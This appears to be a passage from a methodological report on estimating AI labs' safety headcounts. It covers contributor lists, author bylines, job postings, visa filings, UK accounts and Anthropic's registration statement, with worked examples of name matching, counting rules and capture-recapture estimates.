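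Bylines can also give more information than a contributor list. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) marks three of its 19 authors as lead authors and two as senior authors. It also lists affiliations, with 16 authors at Google DeepMind and three at Google Research. One of those three, Jilin Chen, had led safety for the Gemini 1.0 models. The Gemini list gave no affiliations, so a reader using it to count Google DeepMind's safety staff could easily have included him. He may have moved between the two reports, but the byline is better evidence of where he worked.

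Research blogs are a good source on senior people, who may not write many papers. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new version of Google DeepMind's rules for managing severe risks. A year later, Dragan and Popa (2026) signed *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, the post that accompanied the Argon release. This suggests that Anca Dragan had a prominent role in safety at both dates. Four Flynn and Helen King may be missing from the second post simply because it covered a single model, while the first covered a company-wide framework.

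A byline doesn't show how much of a person's time the lab gets. The program for Popa's May 2026 conference talk, *Securing Gemini from Cyberattack Misuse* (Popa, 2026), lists her at both Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley. She adds one person to the lab's headcount but possibly much less than one full-time equivalent. The talk's title also shows what kind of safety work she does.

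Web pages can change after the people named on them have finished their work. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a section about version 3.1 of the framework to its September 2025 post (Google DeepMind, 2025). The 2025 byline isn't evidence that Flynn, King and Dragan worked on that version, though they may have. Team pages on a lab's website have a similar weakness because they often have no date, though they can include people who rarely publish.

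For each name, the analyst should record the paper or post, its date, the person's affiliation and any note on what they contributed. Three corrections then matter most.

**Outside co-authors.** Safety papers often have authors from several organizations, so a search for one lab's name also returns people who work elsewhere. An analyst looking for Anthropic staff who work on monitoring the reasoning of AI models would find *Chain of thought monitorability*, a 2025 paper that OpenAI cites in the Astra card. When it came out, its first six authors were Tomek Korbak and Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, Elizabeth Barnes of METR, Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Joe Benton of Anthropic. Of these six, only Benton belongs in the Anthropic table. His entry should state that he co-wrote a paper on the subject, because the byline doesn't show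 that it was his main job. The analyst would then check the remaining authors in the same way.

**Fellows and visitors.** Anthropic runs a fellowship in which outside researchers work on safety projects with its staff for some months. A fellow, intern or visiting student can be the first author of a paper without ever having been a permanent employee. This is usually noted in a footnote, often with a phrase such as "work done while at". These people did safety work, so it makes sense to keep them in the table, but in a separate column from employees.

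As with the Gemini list, people who build filters and internal tests tend not to appear on papers, and the o1 page gives a rough idea of how many could be missed. If none of the 17 infrastructure people had published on safety, an analyst working only from papers would have missed about a quarter of the 70 people credited for safety on o1. The real gap could be larger, since many dangerous-capability tests also stay private. An analyst could measure it by checking how many of the 70 have a safety paper from around that time. The result would be only a loose guide to what papers miss at labs that name nobody, because some labs let their staff publish more than others do.

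This procedure gives a lower bound on the number of people who worked on published safety research over a given period. The bound rises as the period gets longer, even if the team stays the same size, because people who left are still counted from their old papers while their replacements are counted from new ones. A window of about a year is usually short enough to limit this and long enough to catch people who publish once a year.

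### Why a missing name means little

A lab may leave names off a system card for ordinary reasons, most of them unrelated to how many safety staff it employs.

Security is probably an important reason for leaving names out of the newest models' system cards. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra and tightened access to them. When a model is harder to reach by technical means, an attacker has more reason to target the people with access, with convincing fake messages or pressure. A list of who built the monitoring system would help the attacker choose whom to target.

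Labs also compete hard for researchers. OpenAI's o1 page identifies 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research and sorts the safety staff by specialty, which makes it much easier for rivals to find people to recruit. Some safety staff also have reason to fear harassment. They help decide what a widely used product will refuse to do, and users angry about a refusal, or about harm a model caused, could target whoever the company had named.

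Compiling fair credits for hundreds of people is also slow. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's documents, has 16 entries dated 2026 for Gemini models, and compiling credits more than once a month would be a burden even for a company with nothing to hide. Credits would be a smaller part of the work on a long report such as Argon's, which has 217 pages according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), compared with 14 for the model card.

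Some cards also change after publication. In September 2026 OpenAI revised parts of the Astra card and added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on dots, a line of always-on agents. A contributor list from September 3 would have been out of date by the end of the month unless someone had added the people who tested the later products.

A lab with 30 safety staff and a lab with 300 could each leave out names for any of these reasons, and their title pages would look the same.

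## Counting people on a list and comparing two lists

When a lab publishes names, an analyst can count the people on one list or compare it with a later one. Both tasks involve choices that can change the result severalfold. The GPT-4 credits are good for practice because OpenAI sorted them by function and listed many people more than once.

### Turning a list into a table

The analyst first transcribes the list, with one row per name entry. Each row needs the group, the credit heading, any role title and the name exactly as printed. A standardized version of the name goes in a separate column so that anyone can undo a wrong merge.

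The next step is to merge variants of the same name. OpenAI's GPT-4 list gives Michael Pokorny's name in three forms, two with both of his first names, Michael and Rai, and one with Rai alone. Sam Wolrich also appears as Samuel, Dan Mossing as Daniel, and Mario Saltarelli once as "Salterelli". Janko Altenschmidt is listed among the adversarial testers as just "Janko". A program that compares names letter by letter would count these five people as 11.

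Spelling varies even more between lists. In the o1 credits, OpenAI drops the accents from David Mély and Łukasz Kaiser, the hyphen from Rapha Gontijo-Lopes and the middle name from Scott Mayer McKinney. Chris Hesse becomes Christopher, and Stephanie Lin becomes Steph. Software can strip accents and hyphens, but a person should check the shortened names.

In a typical case, GPT-4 credits Florencia Leoni Aleman for trust and safety monitoring and response, and o1 credits a Florencia Leoni for safety infrastructure. The longer name contains the shorter one, neither list has another Florencia, and the two kinds of work are similar. People with two Spanish surnames also often drop the second. The analyst should merge these entries and mark the match as probable.

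A shared surname alone is much weaker evidence. The only Leike in the o1 credits is Reimar Leike, who contributed to the reasoning research, so matching by surname would wrongly count Jan Leike as still on OpenAI's staff. Similarly, Sarah Shoker, who has several GPT-4 credits, is a different person from Muhammad Shoker, one of the outside testers.

Public records don't always settle whether two similar names belong to the same person. The o1 safety credits include both "Sam Toyer" and "Sam Toizer". *Sam Toyer*, a profile page from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research group where he did his doctorate, lists Toyer as a member of OpenAI's model safety team. This confirms the first name but doesn't show whether the second is a misspelling of it. The analyst should count such pairs both as one person and as two, and report both results.

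The analyst then separates outsiders from staff. OpenAI thanks 41 expert testers by name just after the GPT-4 credits, and a program that collected every name in that part of the report would include them. The analyst also flags Sam Manning, the only tester who is also in the main list.

The last step before counting is to code each heading and title, for example as narrow safety, broad safety only, not safety, or unclear. "Training run babysitting" is easy to code, but "Alignment data", in the vision group, is harder. The only person listed under it, Long Ouyang, led data collection for instruction following, so this may have been ordinary product work. It helps if two people code the list separately and then compare their decisions.

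The published result should include the transcription, the merges, the codes and the date of the list. Otherwise a reader who gets a different total can't find out why.

### 815 entries and 284 names

Learning-AI's *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4* (2023), a blog post published five days after GPT-4's release, reports 815 name entries and 284 unique names. That is an average of 2.87 entries per person.

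A recount by hand roughly confirms both figures. It gives 817 entries, or 815 after removing the repeats for Daniel Kokotajlo and Shyamal Anadkat, who each appear twice under "OpenAI adversarial testers". It also finds 285 different spellings, which merging the variants above reduces to 279 people. Learning-AI doesn't explain how it handled variants, but its total of 284 suggests that it left most of them unmerged. Merging them raises the average only slightly, to 2.92 entries per person.

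The figures behind the average vary a lot, so shares of entries and shares of people differ. The table uses the recount and covers three of the list's main groups.

| Group | Entries | Share of 815 entries | People | Share of 279 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 125 | 15% | 68 | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 181 | 22% | 71 | 25% |
| Evaluation and analysis | 255 | 31% | 128 | 46% |

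The reinforcement learning and alignment group has 45% more entries than pretraining but only 4% more people. Its members have more credits each within the group, perhaps because whoever compiled the list divided that work more finely. The shares of entries for all the groups on the list would add up to 100%, but the shares of people would add up to more because many people are in several groups.

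Learning-AI concludes that GPT-4 was "heavily invested in evaluation and results analysis". Evaluation has the largest share of the three on either measure, but it may not have been a large share of the work. Of the 128 people in the group, 62 were adversarial testers, and some of them may have spent only an afternoon trying to make the model misbehave.

### Three ways to count the same people

An analyst counting the people who worked on safety has to decide how to count someone with one credit for safety and seven for other work. There are three common rules.

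- Any credit: a person counts if they have at least one credit under a safety heading.
- Main credit: each person counts once, under the heading or title that best describes their main role.
- Fractional credit: a person with *k* credits counts as 1/*k* under each of them.

Fractional counts for all the headings add up to the number of people on the list. Main-credit counts do too, if the analyst can assign everyone to a heading. Any-credit counts add up to far more.

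The next table applies the rules to GPT-4's "Model safety" heading, and then to a wider set of headings that adds "Refusals" and "Safety and policy evaluations". Being listed as a core contributor counts as a credit. Under the main-credit rule, a person counts if any of their role titles mentions safety, alignment or refusals.

| Rule | "Model safety" only | Any of the three headings |
|---|---|---|
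| Any credit | 26 | 38 |
| Main credit | 7 | 9 |
| Fractional credit | 4.8 | 10.9 |

For the same list and the same heading, the highest figure is more than five times the lowest.

The fractional figure is low because the 26 people under "Model safety" have 165 entries, an average of 6.3 each. Chong Zhang, who co-led refusals and model safety, has ten entries and so counts as a tenth of a person, while Jason Wei has three and counts as a third. Wei is very unlikely to have done more than three times as much safety work as Zhang. Zhang's other credits include refusals, safety evaluations, adversarial testing and the system card, so he counts for less because he did several kinds of safety work. Coding more headings as safety partly corrects this, which is the main reason the fractional count more than doubles in the wider set.

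The rule makes the opposite mistake with people who have a single credit. Tim Brooks and 11 others appear on the GPT-4 list only as adversarial testers. If an analyst coded that heading as safety, each of the 12 would count as one full person working on safety. But according to TIME, Brooks co-led the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, before he moved to Google DeepMind in 2024. Fractional credits are therefore a poor substitute for full-time equivalents, even though both can produce a figure like 4.8.

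The main-credit rule is closest to what people usually mean by safety staff, but it requires titles. Nine of the 26 people have no title, so the count could be from 7 to 16. One way to classify them is to check whether most of their credits are for safety work, including adversarial testing and the system card. Six of the nine meet this test, which brings the total to 13. Two of those six, Wei and Hyung Won Chung, later appear among the foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research, so safety probably wasn't their main job.

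The main-credit rule is usually best for counting safety staff, with the number of people without titles determining the range. The any-credit count is useful for estimating how many people took some part. The fractional rule works better for comparing whole groups on one list than for counting a small specialty.

### How much of the company the list covers

A count from a list is more useful if the analyst knows what share of the company it covers. The Information reported that OpenAI had 375 employees in February, in an article that is almost certainly from 2023. If everyone on the GPT-4 list was on the staff, its 284 names would be 76% of the company, or 74% using the merged count of 279.

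Coverage of technical staff was probably higher. OpenAI separately thanks its finance, human resources, recruiting and other support teams, so many of the roughly 100 missing employees must have worked in those areas. But the missing people could also include researchers whose work didn't go into GPT-4.

The calculation depends heavily on the date of the headcount. The Information also reports that OpenAI had grown to 770 employees later the same year, and an analyst who used that figure would get 37% coverage for the same list. Even the February figure isn't a perfect match, since the list includes anyone who worked on GPT-4 and left before it came out.

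The same calculation fails for Google and Meta, because the people on their lists and the people in any published headcount are different groups. Google has well over 100,000 employees, most of whom had nothing to do with Gemini, so dividing by the whole company would give a tiny, meaningless percentage. Google DeepMind's headcount doesn't work either, because the list includes people from other parts of Google. Meta's list also omits people who did real work on Llama 3 but for less than the minimum share of the project's runtime. The calculation works for OpenAI in early 2023 because the company was small and much of it worked on one model, but it wouldn't work for OpenAI today.

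### Following people from one list to the next

Johannes Heidecke has eight entries in the GPT-4 credits but only one in the o1 credits, under "Safety Leadership". His number of credits fell while his seniority apparently rose, and he probably managed people who did work he would once have done himself. (He left OpenAI in 2026.)

Jan Leike's six GPT-4 entries cover alignment, model safety, refusals and some of the data work. He isn't in the o1 credits because he had resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, months before the model came out. We know the reason from his public announcement and couldn't have learned it from the list alone.

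The Amelia Glaese on the Gemini list is apparently the Mia Glaese on the o1 page. Several pieces of evidence support the match:

- Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, presented DeepMind's Sparrow dialogue agent. Amelia Glaese shared first authorship with Nat McAleese and Maja Trebacz, and Jonathan Uesato was also an author. All three of these co-authors are in the o1 credits.
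- Laura Weidinger's 2021 paper on the ethical and social risks of language models has a Mia Glaese among its authors. Nine of her co-authors there also worked on the Sparrow paper with Amelia. Neither paper has both an Amelia and a Mia.
- *Lessons from Mia Glaese*, an online profile, describes her as leading OpenAI teams for alignment, human data and capability evaluations. Human data was also Amelia Glaese's responsibility for Gemini.

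None of this directly confirms the match, and the profile is a weak source. But two different people named Glaese are very unlikely to share a specialty and a circle of colleagues, so the match is safe enough to use with a note.

Trebacz is an easier case. She was a core contributor to Gemini and a contributor to o1's reasoning research, and MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, lists OpenAI as her employer and DeepMind as her previous one. At least five other names appear on both the Gemini and o1 lists, including Thibault Sottiaux and Alexander Neitz. Anyone who adds up the staff of several labs from lists of different dates will count people like these twice.

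A new name on a list often means that the lab hired someone, but the person may also have transferred from another team or become eligible for credit under a new rule, or the work may have changed. None of the 17 people under "Preparedness Evaluations" for o1 had a credit under GPT-4's main safety headings, but at least two of them were not new to the company. Elizabeth Proehl had a GPT-4 credit for communications, and Joel Parish had several, mostly for security, privacy and testing.

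A missing name is just as ambiguous. Of the 26 people under "Model safety" for GPT-4, seven have a safety credit for o1, six have only research or leadership credits, and 13 don't appear on the o1 page. Those 13 had not necessarily left OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on trust and safety policy for GPT-4, isn't on the o1 page either, but by her own account she joined OpenAI in mid-2021 and stayed for almost three and a half years. She was therefore there for most of 2024, while her colleagues were building and testing o1.

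When a person appears under different headings in two lists, they may have changed jobs or the lab may have changed its labels. Proehl's move from communications to preparedness is too large to be just a change of labels, but Leoni's move from monitoring to infrastructure could easily be one. A job history or a talk from the period would usually show which happened.

### A systematic study of DeepSeek's authors

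The most thorough published analysis of a lab's author lists is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), which examines where researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained and worked. Zegart and Johnston collected 223 names from the five papers DeepSeek released between January 2024 and early 2025. They then looked for each person in OpenAlex, a public catalog of research, and found profiles for 211 and affiliations for 201.

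Of those 201, more than half (111) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with a US institution at some point. Thirty-one people, whom Zegart and Johnston call the "Key Team", were on all five papers, while 22 were on only one.

DeepSeek changed how it credited people from paper to paper. For its first model, it listed 86 authors and 53 non-authors who worked in business, compliance, data annotation and design. Forty of the non-authors were listed as authors on later papers, so comparing author lists alone would make them look like new hires. Later papers grouped people either by function or into core contributors and contributors, so an analyst can't follow one kind of label across all five papers.

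DeepSeek's functional categories resemble departments more than OpenAI's headings do. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 197 people under research and engineering, data annotation, or business and compliance, and only two appear in more than one category. That is about 1.01 entries per person, so each category's share of entries is almost the same as its share of people.

Zegart and Johnston document the discrepancies between the lists they used, so readers can check their work. The PDF of the paper on the R1 reasoning model had 194 different names, and its entry on the preprint server had 197, apparently including two repeats. Four people were only in the PDF and five only on the server. Those figures imply a combined total of 199, but the study gives 200 in a table and 201 in the note beneath it. The difference hardly affects the results, but readers could not have noticed it if the study had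 published only a total.

Name matching is a more serious concern. The affiliations that OpenAlex lists as current include Boston Children's Hospital and Otsuka, a drug company. It is more likely that OpenAlex combined the records of different people than that someone at a children's hospital helped build a language model in China. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet, and the names in the study include "B. Zhang" and "Y. Q. Wang". Wrong merges would usually add institutions to a person's record and make the researchers seem more international than they were, so this error probably makes the reported share who never left China too low.

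Johnston and Zegart published an update through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, in June 2026. It added two papers, and the pool grew to 356 people even under a stricter inclusion rule. The share with only Chinese affiliations was 53.5% (145 of 271), close to the earlier 55.2%. Thirty-one people were still on every paper. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people if the matching was consistent. This is good evidence of a stable core group, though a lab can credit people who have already left.

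The update puts the Key Team's earlier median at roughly 700 citations, whereas the 2025 study gave 501. The catalog or the matching may have changed between the two editions, which is a good reason to save the underlying data with each count.

### Estimating the people on neither list

Two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many people are missing from both. The method comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. In the formula

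N = (n1 × n2) / m

n1 and n2 are the numbers of people on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated size of the whole group. The idea is that if the second list is a fair sample, the share of its names that are also on the first list should equal the first list's share of the whole group.

A hypothetical lab has 60 safety staff on its first list and 80 on its second, with 40 on both. Half of the people on the second list are also on the first, so the first list presumably covers half of the lab's safety staff. The estimated total is 60 × 80 / 40 = 120 people, of whom 100 are on at least one list and 20 are on neither.

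Estimating a group's size from the overlap between two lists requires three conditions, none of which AI labs meet: the group stays the same between the lists, everyone has the same chance of appearing, and being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other.

Hiring reduces the overlap, because new people can't have been on the first list. If the invented lab had only hired people, the formula would give its size at the second date, and if people had only left, it would give its size at the first. When both happen, the estimate is higher than the lab's size at either date. Suppose the lab has 120 safety staff at both dates, but 30 people left in between and were replaced. Only 45 of the 60 people on the first list are still there, and about 30 of them are among the 80 people on the second list, which again covers two thirds of the staff. The estimate is then 60 × 80 /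 30 = 160.

Prominent people have the opposite effect. Suppose nobody leaves or joins, but 30 of the 120 are senior staff who appear on every list, and the rest of each list is a random selection from the other 90. The two lists would have about 47 names in common, and the estimate would be about 102 rather than 120. Labs seem to credit some people much more regularly than others, as DeepSeek's 31 repeat authors suggest.

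The DeepSeek papers also show that the formula can only estimate the number of people who were eligible for both lists. The first paper had 86 authors, and a paper on a coding model five months later had 39. At least 31 people were on both, so the formula gives no more than 108. Yet a paper that came out between the two credited 156 people, 107 of them for research and engineering. The upper limit of 108 is close to the research and engineering count but below the total, mainly because the first author list left out annotation, business and compliance staff by design.

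The formula doesn't give a useful estimate for OpenAI. The wider set of GPT-4 safety headings has 38 people, the o1 safety credits have about 70, and 11 people are in both, so the estimate is 38 × 70 / 11, or about 242. This is probably too high because of turnover, since OpenAI grew quickly between the two lists and several safety researchers left. But senior people are listed repeatedly, which lowers the estimate by an unknown amount.

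The result is also fragile because the overlap is so small. The o1 credits include safety infrastructure, so it would be reasonable to add GPT-4's three trust and safety headings to the first list. The list would then have 50 people and the overlap would be 13, for an estimate of 269. If the analyst had failed to match one of those 13 names, such as Florencia Leoni's, the overlap would be 12 and the estimate 292.

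## Using job postings and official filings

Job postings and official filings are a useful check on counts from contributor lists because labs produce these records for other purposes and at other times. Postings describe jobs in detail but cover only vacancies. Companies are legally responsible for the totals in their filings, but those totals are rarely broken down to anything as specific as safety.

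### What a posting contains

A typical posting lists the team, duties, location and pay. California requires employers with 15 or more workers to publish a pay range, so most of the labs' US postings include one. Some postings also give the manager's title or describe the larger group the team belongs to.

A team name in a job posting is better evidence that the team exists than a credit heading is, because the lab is trying to hire for it, though the team may not have any members yet. The title of the manager the role reports to is especially valuable, since few public records give reporting lines below the executive level. Pay is a clue to seniority and to how scarce the skills are, but it shows little about influence. The posted figure also usually leaves out shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

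### From a careers page to a count

The analyst starts by saving the whole careers page and the text of every posting, and repeats this on a fixed schedule, such as the first Monday of each month. Web archives can fill in earlier dates, but they may have saved the index page without the postings it links to.

The next step is to remove duplicates, because labs often list one job separately in each city where they would accept a candidate. Suppose a lab advertises 12 safety jobs in one city each and 60 sales jobs in three cities each. The page then has 192 listings, 6% of them for safety. Merging the listings that differ only by city leaves 72 jobs, 17% of them in safety. But the lab may want to hire a separate salesperson in each city, so reporting both figures is best.

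The analyst then codes each job by function. Searching for the word "safety" isn't enough. It would catch site safety jobs at data centers and miss jobs in interpretability. A workable rule uses the listed duties:

- A job is narrow safety if at least half of its duties are research on alignment, interpretability or dangerous capabilities.
- It is broad safety only if it fails that test, but at least half of its duties fall somewhere in the broad definition.
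- It is unclear if the posting is too vague to tell.

Under this rule, OpenAI's opening for a technical lead in safety research counts as narrow, because the duties were to find ways to address misalignment and develop evaluations. Its opening for a safety program manager, who would track safety reviews before launches, counts only as broad. Anthropic's jobs building reinforcement learning environments don't count as safety jobs unless the posting mentions training or testing for safe behavior.

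Comparing shares over time requires some care, because jobs that are hard to fill stay on the page longer. When hiring is steady, the number of open roles equals the number a lab opens per month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. A lab that opens two safety roles a month and takes six months to fill each one will have 12 open. If it also opens 12 sales roles a month and takes one month to fill each, it will have 12 of those open too, even though it is hiring salespeople six times as fast.

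The last step is to read the safety postings in full. The verbs matter, since someone who will "advise on" launches has a different job from someone who will "approve" them. Phrases such as "founding member" or "growing team" also help show whether the team already exists.

### Epoch AI's study of open roles

The main published example of this method is Denain and Hutcheson's study for Epoch AI. In early March 2026 they collected open roles at leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. For Anthropic and OpenAI they also compared the share of sales and related jobs, which they call "go-to-market" roles, with the share a year earlier.

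| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market share of open roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market share, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Technical roles helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Technical roles helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research share, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |
| Sales roles in the US | 52% | 55% |
| Sales roles in Europe | 29% | 21% |
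| Sales roles in Asia-Pacific | 19% | 24% |

The table doesn't show whether the labs were turning away from research, because the study gives no research share for the previous year. The number of research openings may even have risen. At Anthropic, jobs outside go-to-market fell from 83% to 69% of open roles, but the number of those jobs still rose if total openings grew by more than about 20%. For OpenAI, the same is true if total openings grew by more than about 14%.

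Denain and Hutcheson don't report a count of safety roles. They may have counted alignment jobs as research, safeguards jobs as engineering, and model policy jobs under another category. Their figures can still be used to estimate a rough upper limit on some of these roles at OpenAI. Its chip program had 21 openings, or 3% of the company's listed roles, which implies 600 to 840 openings in total, depending on how the percentage was rounded. Research made up 7%, or about 40 to 60 openings. If the study coded all jobs in alignment and dangerous capabilities as research, OpenAI was advertising at most about 60 of them, and probably far fewer, since research includes a lot of other work.

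Job postings list vacancies rather than staff. Denain and Hutcheson also found it hard to tell whether a role would extend an existing product or create a new one, and they note that infrastructure roles often serve several products. Safety engineering has the same problem, because one person may maintain monitoring software used for both security and safety. They don't explain in the article how they treated jobs listed in several cities, which could affect the sales figures in particular.

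Postings are most informative about new projects. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, and Denain and Hutcheson inferred from the listed duties that it would be portable and have a camera. Postings might also reveal a new safety team before anyone on it has published a paper.

A lack of postings is weak evidence that a lab isn't doing a kind of work. xAI had 27 openings for human data work, such as labeling, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated labeling jobs. According to Denain and Hutcheson, the other labs tend to outsource this work or hire for it less visibly. Google DeepMind's postings also revealed little about sales because Google's sales staff handle Gemini. A lab that pays outside firms for red teaming, or relies on a parent company's trust and safety staff, could likewise have few safety openings.

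### Vacancies compared with actual staff

Anthropic has since released figures on its own workforce that can be compared with the postings. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes a report by the company's Anthropic Institute, based on employment records, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of staff over the preceding year. Their number grew, but sales, finance and recruitment grew faster.

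The two sources agree on the direction of change, which makes the Epoch finding more credible. But the mix of vacancies is not a reliable guide to the mix of staff. Research was only 12% of Anthropic's openings in March, yet more than half of its employees were technical, although technical work includes engineering, so the categories don't match exactly. The new positions were also more technical than the careers page might suggest. If the workforce doubled over the year in which the technical share fell from 61% to 56%, technical staff would have made up 51% of the net growth.

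AI is also changing what a posting count measures. About a third of the machine learning managers Anthropic surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI, as did a fifth of the software engineering managers. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. By August, AI agents directed by employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in research organizations. A team could therefore stop advertising jobs and still do more work. These are the company's own figures, from a time when it was preparing to sell shares partly on the basis of its productivity, but they are a good reason not to assume that fewer safety postings mean less safety work.

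### OpenAI's search for a head of preparedness

An outsider can learn a role's pay and purpose from a single job posting. On December 27, 2025, Altman announced on X that OpenAI was hiring a head of preparedness, a safety role. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity and was meant to reduce harms in areas such as mental health and cybersecurity.

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the listing was for a new head who would lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework. This is mostly work on dangerous capabilities, so the job belongs in the narrow safety count.

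The December listing was also good evidence of structure. Business Today's *$5,55,000 plus equity* (2025) reports that it placed the job in San Francisco, within the Safety Systems team. Johannes Heidecke was head of safety systems until OpenAI reorganized in July 2026, so the new head of preparedness probably reported to him or to one of his managers. Engadget, citing Wired, reported that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems after the reorganization. Anyone still relying on the listing by then would have identified the team correctly but been wrong about who led it.

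The listing is much weaker evidence about authority. A person who leads the execution of a framework presumably decides which tests to run and how to interpret them, which can matter a great deal. But neither the duties in these press accounts nor the salary shows that the head of preparedness could overrule the company's leaders on a launch. OpenAI may have offered so much because few people have the necessary skills, or because it expected candidates to have good offers elsewhere.

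OpenAI's listing for a Head of Preparedness was for a post that had existed for some time and that Aleksander Madry had held, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman*. Mashable's *OpenAI looks to hire a new Head of Preparedness*, citing Engadget, adds that OpenAI had gone without a dedicated head since July 2024. Two executives shared the role at first, but one left months later and the other moved to a different team in July 2025. A reader who saw only the listing might have assumed that OpenAI was starting or expanding its preparedness work.

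A team can still exist without a manager, though. In December 2024, OpenAI credited 17 people with preparedness evaluations for o1, five months after the preparedness team last had a dedicated head. The vacancy shows that the team lacked a permanent leader, perhaps for a long time, which could have weakened it in arguments with other managers. It doesn't show how many people were on the team or how well they worked.

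When a posting disappears, the lab may have hired someone, given up or rewritten the job, so the analyst needs separate evidence of the outcome. In this case Engadget reported that OpenAI had filled the job earlier in 2026. (The posting can't settle the later dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team.)

### What the law makes labs report

Companies choose what to put in a job posting, apart from the pay range. They have less choice about what goes in official records, but they don't have to report the number of safety staff in any of the main ones.

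| Record | Legal duty | When outsiders see it | Does it separate safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US visa wage filings | Employers must commit to paying certain foreign workers at least the going wage | In quarterly releases | Only if the job title does |
| UK company accounts | Companies must report their average number of employees | Up to nine months after the financial year for a private company | Only if the directors choose safety as a category |
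| US registration statement (Form S-1) | Companies must register shares before selling them to the public | Often months after a confidential draft | The rules don't require it |
| US annual report (Form 10-K) | Listed companies must report to investors each year | 60 to 90 days after the financial year | The rules don't require it |

#### US visa wage filings

Before a US employer can hire someone on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, it must file an application with the Department of Labor. The application lists the job title, place of work and salary, and the employer commits to paying at least the prevailing local wage or what it pays similar staff, whichever is higher. The department publishes the data every quarter.

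Job postings and official filings are most useful for checking pay and confirming that a lab had a certain kind of job in a certain city. They are poor evidence of how many people do safety work, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use the title "Member of Technical Staff" for many of their researchers and engineers. An alignment researcher can have the same title as someone who builds databases.

Counting the wage filings doesn't give the number of visa workers either. An employer may file again when it extends a worker's visa or the worker moves to another city, and it may file for someone who never starts. The filings also leave out citizens, permanent residents, and people on the O-1 visa for extraordinary ability, which suits prominent researchers and requires no such filing. They therefore cover an unrepresentative part of the staff, and a change in visa rules can change the number of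 filings even when the lab's hiring stays the same.

#### The UK accounts of Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's main UK company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, files accounts with Companies House, the public register of companies. Under the Companies Act 2006, the notes to a company's accounts must include its average number of employees over the year. Companies that don't qualify for the small-company rules must also break that average down by category. But the directors choose the categories based on how the company organizes its work, so they can put all the researchers in one category.

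If a company is growing, the averaging and the delay both make the reported figure lower than its current headcount. Suppose a lab grows steadily from 1,000 to 1,400 employees during a calendar year. It reports an average of about 1,200, and it can wait until the end of the following September to file. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would have about 1,700 employees by then.

The staff figure in Google DeepMind's UK accounts covers a legal entity, which may not match the lab. Many of the lab's researchers work in the United States, where other Google companies can employ them. An analyst should therefore present the figure as the staff of one company, not as a total for Google DeepMind. It can still show whether the London operation is growing, as long as Google hasn't moved staff between its companies.

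### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic was the first of the two leading independent labs to have a public registration statement. It announced on June 1, 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft, and the public version followed on October 26. Its shares began trading on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The filing gives a much better headcount than outsiders had before. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the workforce grew more than fivefold in 21 months, from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 30, 2026. The latest figure was less than four weeks old when it became public. Mowshowitz also gives about 5,300, citing page 228, along with $35 billion in revenue over the previous 12 months. Dividing that revenue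 by 5,300 gives $6.6 million per employee, which matches the company's own figure, so Anthropic evidently used its end-of-period headcount. An average for the year would have given a higher result, since the company had fewer employees earlier on.

US rules require a company to report its number of employees if this is material to understanding the business, but they don't require a breakdown by function. IBTimes UK and Mowshowitz give only the total in their accounts of the filing, though page 228 may give more detail. If the technical share of 56% held through September, the total suggests that Anthropic had about 3,000 technical employees. This is a very loose upper limit for the narrow safety count, because most of those people must have worked on models, products and infrastructure.

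The version of the filing also matters. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes a 318-page document, while Mint gives the length as nearly 440 pages. Mint was probably using a later version, because it cites nine-month revenue, which first appeared in the amended filing of November 2. Page numbers from the October version may not match the later one.

Earlier drafts could be even more useful. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide from the investment software vendor AllMind, a company must publish its registration statement and all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. An analyst can then compare the headcount in the June draft with the October figure and see whether the wording about safety changed.

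#### What the filing shows about safety governance

Form S-1 gives more detail about who controls the company than about who works there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mint adds that a majority of four founders can decide any ordinary matter. These rights are strong evidence of authority at the top because they are legally binding. Mowshowitz thinks, though, that the Trust looks well suited to general governance but not to AI safety.

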